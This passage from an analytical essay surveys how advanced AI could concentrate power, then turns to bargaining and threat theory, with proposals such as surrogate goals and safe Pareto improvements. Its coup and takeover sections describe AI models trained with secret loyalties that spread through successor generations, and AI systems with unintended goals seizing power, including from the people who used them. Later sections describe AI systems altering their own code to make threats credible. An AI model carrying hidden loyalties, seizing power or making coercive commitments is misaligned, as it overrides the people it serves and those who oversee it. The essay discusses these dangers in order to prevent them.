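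Moorhouse also tentatively suggested that having more people with power could help even if the correct values are linear, because each would have more trading partners. Spreading power widely could also help fund shared goods, which may need thousands or even billions of contributors.

Real rulers aren't chosen at random, and OscarD added that people who seek power may have worse values than average. If they are a fifth as likely as the average person to have the correct values, the expected value under a single ruler falls from 0.1% to 0.02%, whichever of the two curves is right. Members of a ruling group may also have joined because they agree with one another, in which case the values of ten thousand officials from one party vary much less than those of ten thousand people chosen at random.

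Whether power stays widely spread matters less to someone who, unlike MacAskill and Moorhouse, expects almost everyone to reach the correct values after enough reflection. MacAskill has been surprised by how many people hold roughly this view, and so think even a single ruler would have quite a good chance of bringing about a near-best future.

### Coups aided by AI

A coup normally fails if too many soldiers and officials refuse to take part. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that AI could remove this obstacle, because a small group could have AI systems do the work of the people it would otherwise have to persuade.

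In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill describes three dangers identified in a 2025 analysis by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Developers could train AI systems to obey a particular leader instead of the law. They could also give systems a secret loyalty that nobody else can detect. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

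AI models that are secretly loyal to someone inside the company that built them could spread widely before anyone used that loyalty. If the company's models help build their successors, each generation can pass the loyalty on, until armies and government offices are running systems that obey that person. The plotters might not need to control the whole army. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the other forces not to intervene.

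The main reason to doubt that a coup will concentrate power is that most powerful people would lose from someone else's coup and so have strong reason to prevent it. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies. MacAskill recommends requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and limiting what even senior executives can do with a company's models. These measures seem practical, but they have to be in place before anyone tries to take power. Governments that fear a rival may deploy military AI before testing it properly, and people who already have authority may be able to remove safeguards that limit them.

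### One country outgrowing the rest

A coup in one country leaves the others independent. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers how one country could come to dominate the others without attacking them. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to make more workers, which produce more output. Davidson models the resulting growth as

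*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is the country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and everyone else has 40%, and the two sides don't trade or share technology. The leading bloc has 86% of world output by the time it has grown tenfold, and 98% by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

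The leader needs more than half of world output at the start, because otherwise the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Cutting off trade would be expensive at first, since no country makes everything it needs. But if output were doubling every year or faster, the leader could soon make up the loss.

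Davidson is more convinced by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. His example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers copied and improved on American training methods. To stop such copying, the American government would have to prevent its companies from selling many AI services and machines abroad, even though the sales would make the country richer. Because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, Davidson also expects companies to build most of the new robots abroad, where each generation would build the next.

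A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the forum version of the essay, thinks leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems did all the sensitive research, because no human would know the secrets. This could protect algorithms inside a data center, but it would do much less to protect the design of a robot that a foreign buyer can take apart.

Davidson also imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on until very few people hold power. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc, or they might sign a treaty to share power. Davidson thinks the fear of being excluded later is unlikely to stop a bloc with a strong common ideology, or a single country whose government can prevent part of it from breaking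 away.

A single company would find it harder. Davidson imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of machinery and other physical capital. To overtake the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world within nine months, it would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. He thinks this is unlikely but possible, and he later raised his estimate of how fast capital could double. The government would also have strong security reasons to intervene.

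A dominant country could still have many powerful people. If 300 million citizens kept equal shares of power and one in a thousand had the correct values, 300,000 people with those values could take part in the bargaining. But MacAskill worries that even a democracy could become autocratic once it no longer needs its citizens' work or military service.

### When people's work loses its value

Governments depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gives citizens some power over them. In *Gradual disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence without anyone seizing power. As AI systems took over work, they would earn most of the income, produce most of the culture people consume, and run more of the government. Each change would make it harder for people to reverse the others.

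Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people could still have income if wages ended, because they would still own companies, land and machines, and could have AI systems invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax most of that income and give it to people. Davidson thinks that if AI does what its owners want, a few people will probably keep power while most lose it. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI does what its owners want is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

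This is a good reply to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it doesn't help the argument from trade, which also fails if only a few owners and officials have power. That argument therefore depends heavily on how many people own capital. A comment on *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* points out that many people already have investments. It also mentions a Foresight Institute proposal for public funds that would own shares in AI infrastructure and robot fleets and pay dividends to citizens.

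Ownership wouldn't have to be equal for this to help, because inequality does much less damage here than leaving people with nothing. Suppose 10 people hold half of all power and everyone else shares the other half equally. Even if none of the 10 has the correct values, the minority of one in a thousand still has 0.05% of the power. If value is √*s*, the expected value is about 2.4%, which is not far below the 3.2% under full equality and about eight times the result if the 10 held everything.

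But people who live on dividends would depend heavily on the state to protect their property. Unlike a worker who loses her savings, an owner whose work has no value couldn't earn a living if she lost her property.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) includes the reply that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. 80,000 Hours worries that the economy could change so quickly that elections would come too rarely to have much influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual decline include only the feedback that makes things worse. He expects people to notice what is happening, organise and fight back, as they have in other periods of technological change. Such resistance seems likely and could change the outcome. But strikes work only while employers need workers, so resistance has a better chance if it comes early.

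### Takeover by AI systems

AI systems might also take power for themselves if they have goals that their developers didn't intend. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power and asks whether people would then lose theirs. He defines power roughly as anything, such as money or useful technology, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. By this definition, AI systems could gain a lot of power while people kept enough to bargain with.

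A human coup could make an AI takeover more likely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power, and couldn't easily use other people to control the AI. If the AI had goals of its own, it could then take power from the plotters.

If AI systems took over, their number would be a poor guide to how varied their values were. A million copies of one model with the same goals would in effect be one ruler. With several independently trained systems, it would be more likely that at least one held the correct values, but all of them might still pursue things that are worthless by those values.

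Developers may be able to improve these odds. MacAskill thinks an AI that cared somewhat about people might take over without violence, leave humanity a flourishing, self-governing society on Earth, and use everything else for itself. That could be enough for a mostly-great future if the correct values are satiable, but if they are linear, nearly all achievable value depends on what the AI does elsewhere. MacAskill suggests it might, for example, make paperclips, run simulations in which it tortures its enemies, or create a flourishing civilisation of AI systems.

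Trying to prevent a takeover can itself concentrate power. A country far ahead of its rivals could slow down at the most dangerous moments without losing its lead, but a single project that controlled superintelligence might never give up that control. MacAskill therefore prefers a lead held by a country with several competing companies and strong legal checks, by a coalition of democracies, or by a fully global project.

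### The distribution of power in late 2026

Economic power is still fairly widely spread among countries and companies. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns as much as 1%. Political power is less evenly spread, since almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

The ability to build advanced AI is much more concentrated. According to Jedlička, a small number of American corporations control leading AI research, while the Chinese state pays for a parallel effort. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and the leading laboratories have better ones that they haven't released. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind.

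A lag of a few months leaves power fairly well spread as long as progress is steady. The same lag would matter much more if AI greatly sped up its own development, because the leader could then gain a large advantage before others caught up. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research.

James Tillman argued in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026 that a change in how models use computing power may speed up progress further. Early reasoning models did better when they worked on a problem for longer, but only up to the longest they had worked during training, while some newer models keep improving far beyond that point. A laboratory can therefore use perhaps 100 or 10,000 times as much computing power on one important problem, such as how to train AI more efficiently, as on a typical training problem. Tillman thinks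 laboratories began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. His evidence is indirect, because outsiders can't see how much computing power companies use on each training problem.

If AI progress depended less on expensive training and more on computing power at the time of use, power could spread or become more concentrated. 80,000 Hours suggests that more companies might be able to compete. MacAskill expects the richest users to have greater cognitive abilities than anyone else, because they can buy the most computing power. Both could be right, since ordinary users might all have very good AI while only a few governments and companies could afford the kind that makes major discoveries.

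Physical industry still gives other countries some influence. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips. MacAskill expects this to give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, because new chip factories take a long time to build.

Access to space may soon become much more concentrated. In a Forethought podcast from November 2026, Avi Parrack and Davidson discuss why the United States could have about 99% of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship rocket is flying. Whoever claims the sunlight that misses the Earth could turn a temporary economic lead into a permanent one. In his 2025 essay, Davidson left open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system's resources. Near-total control of launches would make taking that share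 easier, although rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, lasers or attacks on launch sites.

MacAskill suggests that new space laws and treaties should require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there. He thinks this requirement might meet little resistance today, because the governments concerned don't expect space to be settled rapidly within the next few decades.

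## How threats could cancel the gains

Spreading power widely gives a minority with the correct values more partners to trade with, but it also leaves more groups able to extract resources from the minority by threatening something it cares about. In Forethought's example, Alice wants resources from Bob. Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so she commits herself to mistreating large numbers of them unless he hands the resources over. If he refuses, the animals suffer, and if he gives in, she uses his resources for things he thinks are worthless. Bob would probably think either result worse than a world in which Alice had never existed.

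### Threats, offers and the baseline

An offer promises someone a result better than some baseline, and a threat promises one worse than that baseline. Someone who makes an offer has to give something up if the other side accepts, while someone who makes a threat has to use resources to carry it out if the other side refuses.

People disagree about the baseline for telling threats from offers. Suppose Alice enjoys watching simulated battles in which the soldiers feel real pain, and she tells Bob she will stop if he pays her. One possible baseline is what she would have done if Bob didn't exist. She would have run the battles anyway, so she is making him an offer, and he gains by accepting. Another baseline is what Alice has a right to do. If she has no right to cause such pain, she is demanding money to stop doing wrong, and Bob could reasonably call that a threat.

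If Alice has no interest in battles and plans them only to get Bob's money, she is making a threat by either baseline. But Bob can't easily tell whether she actually wants the battles. Ord's vegetarian had the same trouble with people who started eating meat so they would be paid to stop.

Refusing to trade is also hard to classify as an offer or a threat. In the two-resource example, the majority might refuse any terms that didn't give it nearly all the gains. This is an offer if the baseline is no trade, but a threat to withhold part of what the minority is due if the baseline is an even split of the gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry less about threats to withhold something good, because a threatener can usually put more pressure on her target, for the same sacrifice, by causing a specific harm.

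Courts face the same difficulty. They punish blackmail, but Bob breaks no law by asking Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness distresses her. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that no legal line yet excludes every threat that destroys value, and they suspect an objective one would be very hard to draw.

### What extortion takes

Suppose Alice and Bob own 50 units of resources each. Both have linear preferences, and neither sees any value in the other's projects. For Bob, each unit Alice spends on mistreating animals is as bad as 10 units spent on his own projects are good. If she threatens to spend 5 units this way, the threatened harm equals the value of everything he owns. He would hand over almost all 50 of his units to prevent it, though carrying out the threat would use only a tenth of hers.

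If Bob's values are correct, the world has 50% of achievable value before the threat. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the harm cancels all the good his resources do, leaving a total of zero. If he gives her nearly everything, the total is also close to zero, although no animals suffer. Successful extortion can therefore destroy about as much value as an executed threat, at least on views where happiness can make up for suffering.

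### Nash's model of threats

Alice might not be able to demand that much, since she would rather not spend 5 units on cruelty she has no use for. In his 1950 work on bargaining, Nash took the disagreement point as given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let the parties choose it. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe his model in two stages:

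1. Each party independently chooses what it will do if the talks fail. Together, these choices fix the disagreement point.
2. The parties agree on the Nash bargaining solution relative to that point.

Each party therefore chooses its threat for its effect on the final deal. Suppose the parties can transfer value to each other one for one, and let *s* be the most they can have in total. The first party chooses its threat to maximize its lead over the second if talks fail, and the second chooses its threat to minimize that lead. If *d* is the resulting lead, the first party gets (*s* + *d*)/2 in the deal and the second gets (*s* − *d*)/2. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, credit this result to Lloyd Shapley.

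Suppose only Alice can make threats, and she can divert at most 5 units to cruelty. If the talks fail, she has 45 units of value and Bob has 50 − 50 = 0, so *d* is 45. With *s* at 100, Alice gets 72.5 units and Bob gets 27.5. The future's value falls from 50% of what is achievable to 27.5%, even though no animals are harmed.

Alice gains only because her threat would hurt Bob more than it would hurt her. If a unit of cruelty were only as bad for him as a unit of his own projects is good, failure to agree would leave both with 45, *d* would be zero, and the threat would gain her nothing.

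This kind of advantage can be hard to see. In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, two players can coordinate on a result worth 2 to the first and 1 to the second, or on one worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. If they fail to coordinate, both lose. The first player has an option that leaves her one point ahead whatever the second does, even though their positions look equal. The solution therefore gives them 2 and 1 rather than 1.5 each.

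Kohlberg and Neyman extend the model to any number of players. If a large population can produce nothing without one regulator's approval, the regulator's position is worth about 25% of total output. Two regulators' positions are together worth 42% if both must approve, but only 8.5% if either one's approval is enough. Punishment reduces these sums quickly. If a single regulator expects a penalty equal to half the lost output for blocking production, the position is worth about 6% instead of 25%. If everyone else wanted to settle the galaxies, a group that could ruin the settlement would be in a similar position to the regulator.

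In Nash's model, threats affect only the terms of the deal and are never carried out. Each side knows what the other wants and can do, each is bound by its threat, and a deal is better for both than failure.

The result is slightly weaker if the parties have to act while they bargain. Abreu and Pearce suppose there is a small chance that each party is stubborn and will stick to a fixed plan whatever happens. A flexible party then has reason to pretend to be stubborn too. It can secure almost its full share under Nash's solution by demanding that share and carrying out its threat until the other side gives in. As the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero, both sides can do this, so little can be lost to delay. With a larger chance of stubbornness, this is not guaranteed.

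### Why rational parties might carry out threats

Carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too, so targets have reason to doubt it. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a 1959 lecture, lists four ways to make a threat believable: binding oneself irrevocably, pledging something one would lose by backing down, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing irrational. A threatener who is irrevocably bound cannot back down, even after misjudging the target.

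Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states would fight when war is costly for both sides. In his example, two states divide $100. Each can pay $20 to go to war, with an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. He finds two main reasons why they might still fight.

One cause of war is private information that states have an incentive to misrepresent. If each state is sure it would win, each thinks war is worth $80, and no split can satisfy both. They could correct this by sharing what they know, but each gains by seeming stronger than it is, so neither can simply believe the other. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50%. Japan had better intelligence and a good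 plan of attack, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing the plan could have ruined it.

Bob and Alice both have reasons to mislead each other. Bob can discourage threats by pretending not to care much about animals, and Alice can get more from him by pretending that she would lose nothing by being cruel. If she wrongly thinks his refusal is a bluff, or he wrongly thinks her commitment is one, the animals suffer. Even after a threat has failed, Alice may carry it out so that her next target believes her. Fearon describes the same motive in the target of a threat, a small state that fights a war it will lose in order to become known as hard to subdue.

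The other reason is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal both would prefer. Suppose whichever state attacks first has a 75% chance of winning the $100. Attacking first is worth $55 to each, so each needs at least $55 to keep the peace, but there is only $100 to divide. Both would still prefer an even split to war if they could trust each other to keep to it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both problems, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state nears superintelligence.

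Extortion has its own commitment problem. Bob might be willing to pay Alice to spare the animals, but if she can't commit to asking only once, he has to expect another demand after he pays. He may therefore refuse a price he would have accepted if it were final.

Fearon puts less weight on disputes over indivisible things, such as a throne, because states can usually add money or another issue to the bargain. Such additions work less well for the moral absolutists Ginges and colleagues studied, who became angrier when an offer included money.

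### Races to commit first

If commitments become easy to make, parties may hurry to make them. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents who judge each choice only by its expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat whenever it expects resisting to be worse, even if the threatener created the danger on purpose. It also makes threats whenever it expects the target to give in without retaliating. So whichever agent commits first can largely control the other.

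The simplest case is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other must swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, both crash.

Even agents who want only to defend themselves can end up in such a crash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution gives, and the other as demanding more than Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives. When they meet years later, they are locked into war. In one version of the two-resource example, the Nash solution gave the minority 99% of all units, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gave it about 90%. If the minority's AI has committed to fight for anything up to 99%, and the majority's AI to punish demands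 above 90%, both may think they are being reasonable.

Kokotajlo argues that highly intelligent systems might not avoid this problem even if they foresaw it. They would all benefit from thinking for longer before committing, but each has an incentive to commit before the others do. A system might therefore make its most important commitments while it still understood little about bargaining. He presents the argument tentatively and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

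In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an AI could escape the pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw, but still hoped the proposal could at least stop slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into disaster.

### How much harm executed threats could do

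Suppose the correct values are linear. Let *g* be the share of all resources that does good, at the best possible rate, and *t* the share that goes to executed threats. If each unit spent on threats is *k* times as bad as a unit of the best use is good, the value of the future is

*V* = *g* − *kt*.

If *g* is 0.5, *t* is 0.01 and *k* is 50, the value is 0.5 − (50 × 0.01) = 0, so threats that use 1% of the resources cancel everything achieved with half of them.

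| Badness of threats per unit, *k* | Value if *g* is 50% and *t* is 1% | Value if *g* is 99% and *t* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 98% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 0% | 49% |
| 100 | −50% | −1% |

Even an unlikely conflict can matter. If there is a 10% chance that 1% of all resources will go to threats with a *k* of 50, the expected loss is five percentage points of achievable value.

The size of *k* depends on the moral weight of suffering relative to happiness and on the resources needed to create each. Some moral views give suffering much more weight than happiness. In a footnote to *Better Futures*, MacAskill reports a personal estimate that, given uncertainty about which view is right, bads should get about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. It might also take fewer resources to create intense suffering than equally intense happiness. If it took a tenth as many, *k* would be about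 40 to 100, because the two effects multiply.

Threats are likely to have a higher *k* than most harms that arise as side effects. A factory owner whose digital workers suffer is trying to get work done, whereas a threatener looks for whatever the target would hate most. But what the target hates is not always bad by the correct values. If the target thinks every new life is a harm, the threat could be to create billions of happy people, which a total utilitarian would welcome.

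### Which views survive threats

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider several kinds of moral view and judge whether compromise would lead to a mostly-great future on each. In the case with threats, they assume that executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources.

| Type of correct view | Mostly-great future if some threats are executed? | Mostly-great future if threats are prevented? |
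|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on value, goods and bads counted together, bads not much weightier | Likely | Yes |
| Upper limit, counted together, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Yes |
| Upper limit, counted separately, lower limit at least as far from zero | Unlikely, with a value of zero at most | Yes |
| Upper limit, counted separately, no lower limit or a much more distant one | Unlikely, and probably worse than extinction | Yes |
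| Linear, bads not much weightier | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other views favor similar uses of resources | No |
| Linear, bads much weightier | Unlikely | No |

A linear view can't do better with threats than without them. The table seems to imply that it could, since "uncertain" becomes "no", but the most likely explanation is that MacAskill and Moorhouse state the second verdict more loosely. With or without threats, a linear view needs good hybrids with other people's values, and they think such hybrids are rare.

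Some views with an upper limit on value may be less vulnerable to threats than the table suggests. Suppose 99% of resources do good, 1% go to executed threats, and each unit of threats is 50 times as bad as a unit of good is good. The net good equals what 49% of the resources could provide. On a linear view, the future loses about half its value. But if a view with an upper limit counts goods and bads together, and 0.001% of resources is enough for half of all possible value, the future still scores almost 100%. On such a view, threats do almost no damage until they nearly outweigh the good, at which point the remaining value is quickly lost. If threats are 100 times as bad, the score falls below zero.

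The conclusion about a world without threats seems too optimistic if goods and bads are counted separately. On some views that count them this way, bad uses can spoil the future even if they make up as little as one part in 10²² of the total, whatever the motive behind them. Without threats, a small group could still punish people it considers wicked.

### Whether better people lose more

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that people with the correct values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. In the example of Alice and Bob, if each could spend 5 units on harming the other, and each unit spent was as bad for the other as losing 10 units, their threats would balance and each would keep 50 units. If Bob refused on principle to threaten Alice, he would end up with 27.5.

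It is less clear that the correct values would forbid threats. If they are purely consequentialist, Kokotajlo's argument implies that their followers would make threats whenever doing so served those values. Yet Bob might do badly even if he were willing to make threats. Suppose he could threaten Alice only with suffering that he also minds 10 times as much as losing a unit. If both threats were carried out, he would be further behind her than if he had made none, and by Nash's formula he would end up with 25 units instead of 27.5. People who care about everyone's suffering give others many ways to hurt them, and have few ways to hurt others without also hurting themselves. This seems a better reason to expect them to lose than any reluctance to make threats.

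How much a minority loses to threats also depends on its values. A minority with linear preferences loses value in proportion to what it hands over. If the correct values are satiable, a minority with a 1% share could give nine-tenths of it to extortionists and still get 99% of what it wants, by the satiable formula used earlier.

These judgements are largely untested. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have "not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance". They add that there is little public writing on threats, partly because researchers are reluctant to publish when learning about the subject can make threats more likely. They don't estimate how likely executed threats are or how many resources they might use.

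### The case that threats will be rare

People today seldom carry out terrible threats to win concessions. Carrying out a threat takes resources, victims and their allies retaliate, and courts punish many threats. Someone who gives in to one bully can expect more threats, so victims have a reason to refuse, and a bully who expects refusal has little to gain. Advanced AI could strengthen some of these protections. If parties could verify each other's intentions and sign contracts that nobody could break, both of Fearon's reasons for war would weaken, and the world would look more like Nash's model, where threats are never carried out.

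Kokotajlo accepts that threats and costly fights are rare now but doubts that this will last. An AI could bind itself to a devastating policy by altering its own code, which no human can do, and others might find its commitments easier to believe than a human's. Some AI systems may be too strong to punish. Reputation could also matter less if one threat is big enough to decide everything. People already make brutal threats and fight ruinous wars where no authority can stop them.

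The two sides of this argument partly concern different losses, since better verification and contracts should make executed threats rarer but could make extortion more profitable. A threat that everyone believes rarely has to be carried out. Extortion is already common where officials can get away with it. Kohlberg and Neyman mention municipal employees who impose excessive costs on builders seeking permits. They also note that more than two-thirds of the 176 countries and territories in a 2016 index of perceived corruption scored in the more corrupt half of its scale. A law against threats would help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that all parties would accept one or that it would last. Anyone who expected to gain from threats would have reason to oppose it.

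Executed threats may also have to be extremely rare. Suppose 60% of resources do good and *k* is 50. The future then stays mostly great only if executed threats use less than 0.2% of all resources. Two groups that each owned a tenth of all resources would reach that limit if their talks broke down and each spent 1% of its share on carrying out its threats.

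## Proposals for making threats rare or harmless

### Never giving in

Alice threatens to mistreat animals because she expects Bob to pay her not to. If she were sure he wouldn't, she could only lose resources by making the threat. So Bob might commit to never giving in to threats, and make sure everyone knows it.

Bob's commitment to refuse threats would deter Alice only if she were very confident that he meant it. Suppose she demands 20 of his 50 units and will spend 5 of her own on cruelty if he refuses. If she thinks he will refuse with probability *r*, the threat gains her 20(1 − *r*) − 5*r* units on average, which is positive if *r* is below 80%. If she demands 45 units, the threshold rises to 90%. A reputation for usually refusing would therefore not protect him.

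Refusing to pay does the most damage when Alice has already committed to carrying out her threat. Bob would keep 30 units if he paid, whereas refusing leads to cruelty that cancels out all the good his 50 units do. But if he makes an exception for such cases, everyone who wants to threaten him will commit first.

AI systems in a commitment race could try to avoid disaster by making commitments that lapse if they turn out to be incompatible with the other side's. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that each system might stick with an unconditional commitment because it worries that the other would exploit a conditional one by demanding more.

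Refusal also makes threateners worse off, which gives them a reason to punish it. Baumann (2018), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, warns that they would aim the punishment at what the target really cares about, to discourage others from adopting the same policy. He doesn't think this settles the matter, and a firm policy of refusal might still be worth having.

Bob would also have to distinguish threats from genuine offers to trade. If he refused everything that looked like a threat, he would turn away people who honestly wanted payment to give up something they enjoyed.

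### Giving threats a harmless target

Baumann's own proposal is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an agent adopts so that threats will target it instead of what the agent originally cared about. He imagines an agent that wants money but cares more about staying alive. It decides to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A blackmailer can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill the agent. The agent may still pay, but it won't be killed if it refuses.

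People can't easily change what they care about, so the proposal mainly concerns AI systems that act for them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob's business leaves a market. Bob tells his AI agent to treat the rival burning $100 as exactly as bad as the advertisements.

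He could do the same for the animals. Suppose an AI agent negotiates for him and treats Alice destroying 5 of her own units as equally bad as her spending them on cruelty. Alice again demands 20 units, and the agent gives in to either threat 80% of the time. Each person's result, by their own values, is as follows.

| | Alice, with either threat | Bob, if she threatens the animals | Bob, if she threatens to destroy her own units |
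|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| The agent refuses and she carries out the threat | 45 | 0 | 50 |
| Average | 65 | 24 | 34 |

Bob gains 10 units on average and Alice loses nothing. The scheme depends on her losing nothing, because she chooses which threat to make. If the agent gave in to the harmless threat only 60% of the time, that threat would be worth 60 to her instead of 65, and she would go back to threatening the animals. In practice, Bob would want to make the harmless threat slightly better for her than the harmful one.

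He shouldn't make it much better, though. If Alice could get the same response by destroying a single unit, she would gain by threatening an agent that refused up to 95% of the time, instead of up to 80%. More people would then try to extort resources from him.

The right balance also depends on the threatener. Death threats are illegal and making platinum spheres isn't, so people who would never have threatened murder might threaten to make spheres. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, examines drawbacks that only the threatener knows about, such as damage to its reputation. A company that would lose customers by mistreating animals might be willing to threaten to waste money, while someone who wanted to be feared might still prefer to threaten the animals.

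A threatener could also increase the pressure by targeting the surrogate goal and the agent's original goal at once. Baumann therefore suggests a surrogate goal with no upper limit. If the agent minds larger spheres more, a threatener who wants more pressure can threaten to make a larger sphere instead of also targeting the original goal.

The problem is harder when many people care about the same thing, as a minority with the correct values would. If each of them chose a different surrogate goal, a threat to the animals would still put pressure on all of them, so Alice might prefer that threat. If they all chose the same surrogate goal, people who cared only a little about animals could end up making concessions to stop threats they would previously have ignored. Ideally, people with similar values would have similar surrogate goals, but Baumann doesn't know how they would coordinate on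 this.

Finally, Alice has to believe that the agent has the goal. Once the agent has it, it has a reason to hide it, since being known to hate platinum spheres invites threats to make them. Baumann suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the goal into an AI system from the start. A sufficiently advanced threatener might be able to check for the goal by accurately simulating the agent.

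### A first test with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give surrogate goals to language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and tested whether a model responded to both the same way.

Explaining the idea in the prompt worked much less well than the best alternatives. One was to train the model further on examples. Another, which did about equally well, split the task into three prompts. The first has the model check whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. If so, the second has the model rewrite that threat as an ordinary one. The third gives the model only the rewritten version and asks for a response. This keeps the fact that the real threat is harmless out of the final prompt, where it might have made the model more likely to refuse. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side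 effects on the model's other behavior.

These results suggest that developers could build the target's half of the scheme with fairly simple tools. The further training used GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models. But the experiments measured only how the target responded, and the harder question may be whether a threatener would believe that the target has the surrogate goal and threaten that goal instead.

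### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. It is "safe" because nobody has to predict what would otherwise have happened.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts more than its own. Each commission chooses whether to demand or yield the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can invade one without, so both commissions will raise armies. The payoffs are as follows, with the first country's listed first.

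| | Second country demands | Second country yields |
|---|---|---|
| First country demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| First country yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. Without armies, the payoffs would be the same, except that if both demanded the desert, neither would be harmed and each would receive a payoff of 1.

The parliaments can therefore agree that each will forbid its commission to raise an army, provided the other does too, and will tell it to treat two rival demands as if they were still worth −3. A parliament could enforce this by paying its commission according to the table. The commissions now face the same choices as before, so they should make the same decisions. Whenever they would have gone to war, they make harmless rival demands instead.

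If each commission would demand the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's only symmetric equilibrium, war would break out one time in 16, and the agreement would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments can sign without knowing this. Even if each is convinced that the other side would yield, and so would reject a coin toss or an equal division, both should still accept this agreement.

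The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option when another is better for them whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Even then, improvements can be hard to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast for every large game.

The assumption about games with the same structure seems the easier one to doubt. A commission that knows there can't be a war may be less cautious than one that fears it, whatever its instructions. There is also a gap in the argument, which the Center on Long-Term Risk credits to Oesterheld. The agreement is better than telling the commissions to do their best in the original game, but this doesn't show that it is better than some other instruction, such as always demanding the desert.

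### Selling the losses

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how payments can help. In one version of Chicken, two drivers get 3 each if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, they crash and get −9 each.

The drivers agree to play only on paper. Whatever they write down, they will both swerve in reality, for a total payoff of 6, and then make payments so that each ends up with their payoff from the paper result. If the paper result is a crash, their payoffs must total −18, which leaves 24 units over. They can't keep these, because that would make a crash less frightening and change how they play. But they can sell the right to the leftover units in advance and split the price.

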